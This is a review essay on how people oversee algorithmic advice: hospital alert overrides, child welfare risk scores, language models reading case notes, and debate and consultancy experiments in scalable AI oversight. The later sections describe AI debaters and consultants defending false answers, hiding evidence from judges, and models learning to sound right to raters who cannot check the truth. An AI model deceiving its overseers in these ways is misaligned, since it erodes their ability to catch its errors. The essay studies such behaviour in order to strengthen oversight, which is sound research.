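Clinicians who plan to monitor a patient rely on a later check. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports on 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden a warning that their drugs together might disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week, 90% had a heart tracing. Doctors changed the treatment of only three patients, each time after the tracing showed a dangerous reading. Only five tracings were explicitly ordered because of this risk, so it is unclear how much of the monitoring the alerts caused.

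### Absent facts and unused facts

When a clinician does know a fact the alert rule doesn't use, that fact may or may not be in the patient's record. Giving the software access to the whole record would remove the clinician's advantage only if the fact is already there. Otherwise, someone must first ask the patient or run a test, and then record the result.

Typed comments show why clinicians override alerts better than menu choices do. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, with comments that included "home BP excellent" and "Pt refuses". The alert relied on clinic readings, which are higher for some patients because they are nervous there. The record may not include a patient's home readings, and it can't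 include a refusal until someone has asked the patient.

Other comments point to facts already on file. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues investigated 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group by reading comments from annoyed clinicians. They found that 62 rules were broken and fired contrary to their own logic. One recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because carvedilol was filed under a different class. Another 13 rules worked as written but left out important data from the chart. One called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine without checking whether the drug was a pill or an eye drop.

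A large share of a hospital's alerts can arise because the software doesn't use relevant facts. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Half of them concerned two blood thinners. The software looked for orders within a week of each other, even if the patient never took both drugs at once, and doctors were usually switching from one to the other. Pharmacists checked 8,159 of these overrides and found both drugs still active in 88. The ordering system contained the prescription dates that would have prevented most of the alerts. In Geneva, 47% of the alerts depended on drugs that patients could take as needed, and the software counted these whether or not the patient had taken any lately.

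When a medication alert is wrong because it didn't use facts held in another part of the computer system, the doctor who corrects it is making up for a missing connection between the two parts. The patient histories in the radiology experiment were also facts that went unused.

### What a rule that used earlier doses would leave

In the Alabama study, Masud and colleagues examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that the hospital's prescribers received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the hospital's own records showed that the patient had received the drug before, usually after the allergy was listed, but the alert software did not use this information. The figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the software withheld alerts in such cases.

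| Rule | Alerts withheld | Alerts still shown |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 0 | 101,492 |
| Withhold if the patient has had the drug since the allergy entry | 52,776 | 48,716 |
| Withhold if the patient has ever had the drug | 71,357 | 30,135 |

The broadest rule would also withhold 718 alerts that prescribers accepted. An earlier dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, since a reaction may have come later or gone unrecorded. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in people who took them safely before. The systematic review describes a clinician who overrode a vancomycin alert because the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the patient then developed a rash. However, in 56% of all the Alabama cases, the patient later received the drug again on a new order, which would be surprising if the earlier doses had done obvious harm.

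Under the broadest rule, prescribers would still see about 30,000 alerts a year, and if they behaved as before, they would override 98.8% of them. Some patients whose alerts were overridden may have taken the drug safely at another hospital, a fact missing from the alert system's data. Others may have had a side effect that was recorded as an allergy. Nausea and vomiting made up 31% of the reactions listed in overridden alerts, and a better rule could screen out many of these alerts without new data. In other cases, the patient may have needed the drug enough to justify the risk. The records do not show how many overrides belong to each group.

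It is also unclear whether prescribers were relying on the earlier doses when they overrode the other 70%. If earlier tolerance were their main reason, they should have accepted many more alerts when the patient had no record of taking the drug, but they accepted only 1.2% of those alerts, compared with 1.0% of the rest. The severity of the listed reaction also made little difference, as they overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. None of the nine override reasons that Masud and colleagues list mentions tolerance. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect these alerts and click on a meaningless reason. This habit is the opposite of automation bias, but it can equally cause physicians to miss the rare alert that matters.

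Masud and colleagues nevertheless suspect that most prescribers knew the patient had tolerated the drug, and the override rates cannot rule this out. Doctors choose the drug before the alert appears, and those who know that a patient has a dangerous allergy will usually order something else. The override log does not include those decisions. Prescribers could therefore use what they know when they write the order and then dismiss nearly every alert without thinking.

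In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied warnings about ibuprofen and similar painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. These alerts draw attention to a genetic result that the clinician may not have in mind. Unlike in Alabama, clinicians' decisions clearly depended on the patient's history. They accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not been prescribed such a painkiller before, but only 40% for patients who had.

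Earlier use is less reassuring with these painkillers, because the risk of a stomach bleed grows with long use at high doses. The study counted clinicians' responses, not bleeds, so it cannot show whether clinicians were right to rely on earlier use. Withholding alerts for every patient with an earlier prescription would have prevented 845 of the 882 overrides, but it would also have removed 567 of the 1,479 alerts that clinicians accepted.

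Masud and colleagues mention that hospitals also hesitate because they fear lawsuits over disabled alerts, and because commercial software lets them filter allergy alerts only by the type and severity of the reaction. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses going further and letting the software propose a correction to the allergy entry, which raises the question of who may approve the change. Masud and colleagues also suggest the more cautious option of showing the earlier doses in the alert, or in a note that does not interrupt, and leaving the decision to the prescriber.

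## Field studies of child welfare screening

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect each year and cannot visit every family. For each report, workers decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Some agencies now give them a risk score to help. Two child welfare agencies offer better evidence than hospital override logs, which contain little about why clinicians rejected an alert. A software fault produced wrong scores at one agency, and researchers made the score available for a random subset of families at the other.

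### What workers hear and what the score uses

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker who takes a call hears the caller's account and can look up the people involved in county records on earlier child welfare cases, criminal history and more. The records contain hundreds of items, too many to weigh systematically for each call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20.

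The tool uses two statistical models. One estimates the chance that the agency will place a child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a rank from 1 (the lowest twentieth of cases) to 20 (the highest). It displays the highest rank that either model gives any child in the report. If the placement rank is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

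Neither model uses what the caller said, so a worker who hears that a child came to school this morning with a burn has information the models lack, even if the county's records are complete.

### The Allegheny glitch

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool's live database queries were wrongly returning zero for some inputs. A false zero for the number of earlier child welfare cases, for example, could make a family look safer than its records implied. Some scores were too low and others too high, though most were right or nearly right.

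De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards to see whether workers had followed the wrong ones. They examined 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the agency to investigate and those linked to ongoing investigations. The clearest difference was among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated reports accepted for services |
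|---|---|---|
| Score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Score was right or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers who only followed the score would have investigated both groups at the same rate. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services, and the second column of figures uses that decision to check the screening workers' choices. Out of every 100 reports with a score that was too low, workers investigated about 60 and the agency opened a case for 30 or more. Out of every 100 other reports, workers investigated about 30 and the agency opened a case for four or five. So the families whose risk the tool underestimated did need help more often, and workers investigated them more often. This check leaves out families nobody visited, and the family's history may also have influenced the social worker's decision.

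Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated reports with these scores less often, but only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale. The tool marked some reports as needing a supervisor's approval to screen out. Workers investigated 66% of all the marked reports, and still investigated 57% of those marked by mistake.

Workers had access to both the call and the correct records, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell which they had used. A worker might have looked up the family and found the earlier cases that the tool had counted as zero. Repairing the database query would then have made the worker's correction unnecessary. Or the caller might have described something alarming, which a repaired tool would still have missed. Families with worse histories may also prompt more alarming calls, so workers who never opened the records or noticed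 an error in the score could have produced the same figures.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a key factor, along with the experience workers had gained by reading them before the tool existed. They wonder whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

The recalculated score is also a forecast from the same kinds of records, so it can also be wrong. Some of its inputs changed for reasons unrelated to the fault. For example, the person identified as the perpetrator can change as a case develops. An investigation might therefore turn up facts that raised the recalculated score, making it look as if the worker had spotted an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have mattered much less than the false zeros.

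They also found that workers investigated 71% of the reports with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more after the county introduced the tool, up from 58% of similar reports before. Yet workers investigated these reports about as often when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made so little difference, something else must have changed. Having a score may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general.

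### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. They heard the caller's allegation read aloud, looked up the family's history and had to agree on what to do. They could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, but only for randomly chosen households. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

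The designers trained the tool on about 500,000 past records to predict whether the agency would remove a child to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. The tool did not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. Workers could already look up nearly all the information it used.

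The score therefore gave workers a summary but almost no new facts. Only the workers had the caller's account, and they knew the score left it out. In the house-price experiment, however, reminding people what a model lacked did not make them significantly more accurate.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the workers had. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a difference that would arise by chance 4.6% of the time, again if the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit were less common. Much of the benefit seems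 to have gone to a few children, since the share with extreme harm was 0.6% instead of 1.5%.

These results are encouraging but not secure. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of hospital visit before the trial, but did not decide beforehand how to combine them into an index. The number of new reports about the children did not clearly fall. A coding error also moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. If none of those 80 had made any of these hospital visits, the fall in the index would shrink to 0.041 standard deviations and would have a 10% probability of arising by chance.

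Workers chose about 30% of children for investigation whether or not they had the score, and in both groups they chose high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, so they were not simply following the score. But the score changed which children they chose. Among children they screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had a score. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, and investigators visited none of these children after the first report, so the teams with a score had probably screened out safer children. When the team had a score, investigators, who did not see it, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had none.

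Without the score, workers did not use their information well. Among children scoring 16 to 20, those they investigated had suffered less harm in the previous six months, judging by hospital records, than those they screened out. With the score, this difference disappeared. Like most of the bail judges, the workers had relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, but these were not enough for good decisions. Since the score added almost no facts, the improvement must have come mainly from workers making better use of what they could already find out.

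### What changed in the discussions

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams wrote as they talked. One team noted scores of 8, 2 and 1, then wrote that the family had used a crisis centre, that there were no marks or bruises, and that the allegation did not meet the criteria for an investigation. The team screened the report out and offered voluntary services.

When a score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "current" and "prior", rose from 65% to 69%. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed since.

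The evidence for this is thin. Grimon and Mills chose the groups of words with the tool's design in mind, and both increases are small. Their list of words about time includes "past", "history" and the name of the state's record system, so some of the increase in those words may come from extra talk about the history that the score summarises rather than about the new allegation.

Their results by type of report fit the explanation better. Almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. A quick summary should save the most effort in these cases. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded workers to consider the family's past.

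### Would the score alone have done better?

The law did not allow a group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate, so Grimon and Mills used the children whose teams did not have the score to estimate what would have happened under such a rule. Their hypothetical rule selects the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that the workers investigated.

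| Workers' decision | Rule's decision | Harm assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Screen out | Screen out | As observed |
| Investigate | Screen out | As observed, so losing the visit does no harm |
| Screen out | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit, R |

They tried a range of values for R and set the minimum harm for any child at the level for someone with no relevant hospital visits. When R was below one standard deviation, which they consider realistic, workers with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

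The third row of the table favours the rule because it is based on the assumption that cancelling a visit does no harm. The fourth is based on the assumption that adding a visit prevents harm. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the rule will look at least as good as workers without the score, so the narrow lead of workers who had the score is more impressive.

The fourth row uses a less generous assumption, that every child gets the same benefit. The most seriously harmed 1% of children were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average. If a visit would have halved the harm to a child 10 standard deviations above average, it would have prevented 5 standard deviations of harm, but the calculation counts only 1 because R is set at 1. A rule that reached a few such children could therefore prevent more harm than this best case.

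The rule is also a weak baseline because it ignores the allegation. A child with no history gets a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse. The comparison supports keeping workers alongside this particular score, but a model that also used the allegation might do much better.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether workers should have relied on the score a little more, for example by always investigating children who scored 20. When workers did not have the tool, the children with that score whom they screened out later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When workers had the tool, the figure was about 0.1, although they investigated no more of these children. They had become better at choosing which high-scoring children to investigate, so a compulsory rule had less room to improve their decisions.

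### The level of risk and the benefit of a visit

Workers may depart from a risk score because they have a different aim. The law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but child welfare workers must also decide whether an investigation would do any good. In this made-up example, each row is a group of families with similar records.

| Families | Harm without a visit | Harm with a visit | Share visited in the past | Harm in past records | Harm a visit prevents |
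|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 80% | 16% | 30 points |
| B | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0 points |
| C | 50% | 45% | 60% | 47% | 5 points |

A model trained on past records would rank group A as the safest, because visits had protected most of those families. Ranking the groups by their risk without a visit would put C first and A second. An agency trying to prevent the most harm would start with A.

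Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, study the first of these problems, in which past decisions distort the recorded outcomes. One remedy is to train the model only on families that workers screened out. The model then estimates a family's risk without a visit if, among families with the same recorded facts, the workers' decisions were unrelated to how the families would have fared without one.

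That condition fails if workers had useful information that was missing from the records. Suppose two families have the same records, but one caller describes a serious injury and the other a messy kitchen. Workers investigate the first family and screen out the second. A model trained only on screened-out families will underestimate the risk to families like the first. This remedy becomes more misleading as workers get better at using what callers tell them.

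Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for such predictions. Without guidance in the prompt, none of the six older models accounted for the effect of past decisions in the child welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their responses. In another 57%, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not deal with it in the code. The newer models had the statistical skill, since they nearly always wrote suitable code once the prompt described how decisions affect outcomes and what the prediction was for.

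In Colorado, workers may not have investigated high-scoring children more often because a child can be at high risk without being likely to benefit from a visit. In the year before the new report, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. A recent investigation suggests a troubled family, but it may also mean that another visit would add little. The same fact can therefore justify both a high score and a worker's decision not to investigate. Training the tool to predict the benefit of a visit might remove this disagreement, but giving it more facts would not.

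Grimon and Mills favour this explanation, but their evidence is indirect because they did not measure how much each child would gain from a visit. The workers would have made much the same choices if they had been trying to minimise risk and had learned from the calls which high-scoring children were safe.

The law also gives workers reason to depart from the score. In Colorado, the agency must investigate some allegations and may not investigate others, whatever the score. A worker who screens out a high-scoring child may be applying this rule to what the caller said. In that case, the worker has both a fact that the tool lacks and a duty that its designers left out. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that workers in Allegheny County might trust the score as a measure of risk and still have good reason not to act on it.

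Fairness is harder to classify. Grimon and Mills estimate that the imaginary rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. They think the workers' concern for equity probably played a part. But a low-income family can have a long record partly because it has had more contact with public services, and a worker who hears a minor allegation may screen it out without thinking about equity. Either explanation would produce the same investigation rates.

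The score also seems to have helped workers correct a racial disparity in their decisions. Without it, they investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain. If the change is real, the workers' decisions without the score probably did not reflect their values, since Grimon and Mills found that they were keen to treat families more equally.

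### Case notes and the forms beside them

Much of what caseworkers learn about a family goes into written notes, which older risk tools do not use. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared such notes with ratings on a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. Caseworkers in Washington State had written notes on each investigation and rated the family on the form from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). Earlier researchers had coded the notes for 2,000 cases, so Saxena and colleagues could check whether the notes and ratings agreed.

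| Subject | Notes describe a risk, but the form says "no risk" | Notes say there is no risk, but the form says moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column of percentages covers only cases where the notes described a risk, and the second only cases where they described none. The same caseworker usually wrote the notes and filled in the form, so the gaps do not come from one person knowing more than another. An algorithm trained on the forms would still lack the information that the caseworker put only in the notes.

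The notes and the form can also differ without either being wrong. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a caseworker who finds that a child suffered sexual abuse and rates the risk as high on the form, but who may write in the notes that there is no continuing risk because the child's main carer has acted to protect them. Some of the mismatch arises because the form is meant to predict whether abuse will recur, while caseworkers concentrate on whether the child is safe now.

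Forms also contain caseworkers' opinions. How well the parent cooperated with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of overall risk in the model that Saxena and colleagues fitted to the ratings. A caseworker who gets on badly with a parent may rate that parent as uncooperative, and an algorithm trained on the form would use that rating as if it were a fact about the family.

### Language models that read the notes

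Language models can now read the notes. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used one to identify types of substances in child welfare records. *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (2025) offers a benchmark for choosing models for such research. Once a model can reliably extract facts like these, they are no longer available only to the people who read the file.

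Some of what caseworkers learn from notes is harder for a model to extract. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) gave 6,031 notes from 100 Canadian cases to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that could run on the researchers' own computers. The model labeled each note by whether the family or caseworker was working on an activity in the family's service plan. Its agreement with a human reader (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for the shortest cases but 0.40 to 0.47 for the longer ones.

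The model made some mistakes because it lacked facts. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so it often could not determine whether the right parent had done something. It also failed to recognise a hospital's initials or to connect "Form 1" in a note with mental health care. Other mistakes came from poor judgment, such as treating any mention of safety as progress on a "safety plan". The model was small and far weaker than the best available in 2026, and better models would probably avoid many of these errors.

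A better model would not settle every case. In one case, the plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator, but the caseworker ended up mediating between them, which was not part of the job. Moon and colleagues found that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, while frontline workers might, because this kind of help builds trust with families. Everyone had the same note, but they differed over what a caseworker's job should include.

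In the 2026 study *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, 581 social workers and ChatGPT answered predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals, using the same written facts. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of the 12, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. The study gives no sign that social workers judge better than the model when neither has extra facts. However, it compares ChatGPT with the average individual, whereas the Colorado workers decided in teams.

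A model could also read the caller's allegation if agencies made the text available. Grimon and Mills warn that this might not improve decisions. They suggest that withholding some facts from the model reminded workers that their own effort mattered, and may have been essential to the trial's benefits. But the trial could not test this, because no team had a score that used the allegation.

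## Debate experiments in which the AI knows more than the judge

In the hospital and child welfare studies, the overseer often had information that the software lacked. In debate experiments, the AI, or a person playing its part, knows more than the overseer, whom researchers call the judge. If the judge can still pick the right answer, oversight can work even when the overseer has no information that the AI lacks.

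### How debate and consultancy work

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that people can no longer check directly. In a typical version, the judge has a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Two equally capable debaters each defend one answer. They write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns attacking the other's case and repairing their own. In some versions, the judge can ask questions between rounds. The judge then picks an answer, and the debater who defended it wins. In training, the winner is rewarded.

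Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A debater who makes a false claim faces an opponent who knows just as much and gains by exposing it. The judge therefore only has to recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge asks questions and then chooses. In most experiments a coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be correct half the time. Consultancy imitates a bad case of ordinary AI training, in which people rate a model's answers but can't tell which are true, and the model learns to sound right.

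### Stories the judge could not read

The first clear success came from an experiment in which people played every role. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long, while the judge saw only a question about the story and two answers. Because the plot was invented, general knowledge didn't help, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

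A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the story. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

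log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 80% on the right answer scores −0.32, and one with 80% on the wrong answer scores −2.32. Continuing costs only 0.05, so it pays whenever the judge expects to learn much from another round.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter and used 39% less quoted text. The comparison was not tightly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. They found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 was the debater and consultant, and suspected this was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

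In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from AI models on the same kind of story by having GPT-4-Turbo generate 16 versions of each argument and using the best one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Michael reports that human judges now did better with debate than with consultancy, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Human judges also did better than model judges under every method.

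Much of this success comes from the quotations. A debater can lie about what a passage means but not about which words it contains, so each quotation gives the judge a fact that doesn't require trusting the debater. Consultants can quote too, but a consultant alone chooses what the judge sees. As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who sees no evidence against a consultant's answer cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present any such evidence.

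The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In the all-human experiment, 52% of wrong decisions in consultancy came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. Of the wrong decisions in debate, 46% came from the honest debater missing a useful argument or passage, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. Khan and colleagues likewise traced most wrong decisions in their debates to the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. Some answers are hard to prove with short quotations. For example, a character's motive may be clear only from the whole story.

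So these judges started with no relevant facts and ended with a few verified ones that the two opposing debaters had selected. Debate worked at least partly by giving the judges information the debaters already had. It might be less useful to a judge who already has every fact and needs help with the reasoning.

### What remains when nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared questions on which the AI had information the judge lacked with questions on which it did not. They used nine sets of 128 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. For three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a tool verified their quotations. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions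 about images, everyone had the same material.

| Debate compared with | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Better | Better |
| Judge answering alone | Better | Little or no better |
| Judge answering with the article | Worse | Does not apply |

When researchers could simply give the judge the article, that worked better than holding a debate about it.

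Debate improves accuracy less when the judge can read the article, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a judge without the article guesses and is right half the time. If a debate brings out a decisive passage for 60% of questions, the judge gets those right and guesses the rest, so accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points. Now suppose the judge can read the article and finds the decisive passage unaided for half the questions. Guessing the rest gives 75% accuracy. If the judge again has the decisive passage for 60% of questions after a debate, accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of only 5 points.

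In mathematics there may be no passage to find, so the judge has to tell valid steps from invalid ones. A judge who can do that reliably may not need much help. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that models have little practice at judging debates because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coin toss makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI choose which answer to defend. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

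A harder test is whether people with a debate do better than people who trust a model that is usually right. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, too close to the model's score to distinguish from it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who just heard a leading model argue for its own choice.

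They also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who questioned an unreliable chat assistant outscored both the assistant and unaided people. On the exam questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

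That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if questioning never exposes a mistake. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and uses the model's answers for the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, which is 12 points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, and the person adds only 1.5 points. In the abstract of their conference talk, Recchia and colleagues describe the participants' contribution as knowledge that the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

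The evidence is indirect, since hard questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the pattern did not appear when the questions were about a long story, and nobody could have answered those from memory. Part of a well-known success for scalable oversight may therefore have come from the overseers' private information.

### A critic whose claims the judge can check

More recent experiments give the judge the whole problem and better help. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic running on the same model decides whether to agree with it. Neither has to defend an answer it would not choose. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the study's consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so the comparison with debate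 does not depend on requiring a model to lie.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with answers that software can check. They scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not score well by approving every solution.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
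|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The improvement for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

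A gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited, since the gpt-oss debater outperformed its judge by about as much as the larger Qwen debater outperformed its own. Elasky and colleagues found two other differences. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was involved, often just summarising the disagreement. Because the two differences occurred together, the study cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

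A critic might make a good objection to a program by naming an input that makes it fail. A judge who would never have thought of that input can still follow it through the code. The judge learns where to look, not a hidden fact about the problem, and must still be able to test the answer. This may be why one critique was enough and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### People who start with the wrong belief

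Those judges were all models, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested people, using little-known facts about science and technology. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably guess that American policy in the 1970s dealt with research into them rather than an existing market. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs like this one. Each person chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

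Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so the main result rests on only a fraction of them. The debate group also started below 50%, so guessing again would have raised its accuracy towards that level. The consultancy group started above 50% and had no such room to improve. The final gap between the groups was about 9 points, smaller than the debate group's 16-point rise.

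Judges reached 84% in the story experiment, where they had verified quotations. In this experiment, the debaters had no source text to quote, and the judges had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe. The tasks and debaters differ too much for a direct comparison, but 57.6% is a modest result for a method meant to supervise systems that know more than people do.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must revise a belief. The stronger models probably already knew most of the facts from their training.

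### Letting the AIs settle the dispute

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models that gave different answers work together to resolve their disagreement instead of debating. The models looked for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differed. Each then examined the other's evidence and could switch answers. They stopped when they agreed or ran out of turns, and a weaker judge decided. On expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

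The method's advantage comes largely from relying less on the judge. Suppose the two models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 30%. The judge accepts any answer they agree on.

| Judge's accuracy when the AIs disagree | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 74% |

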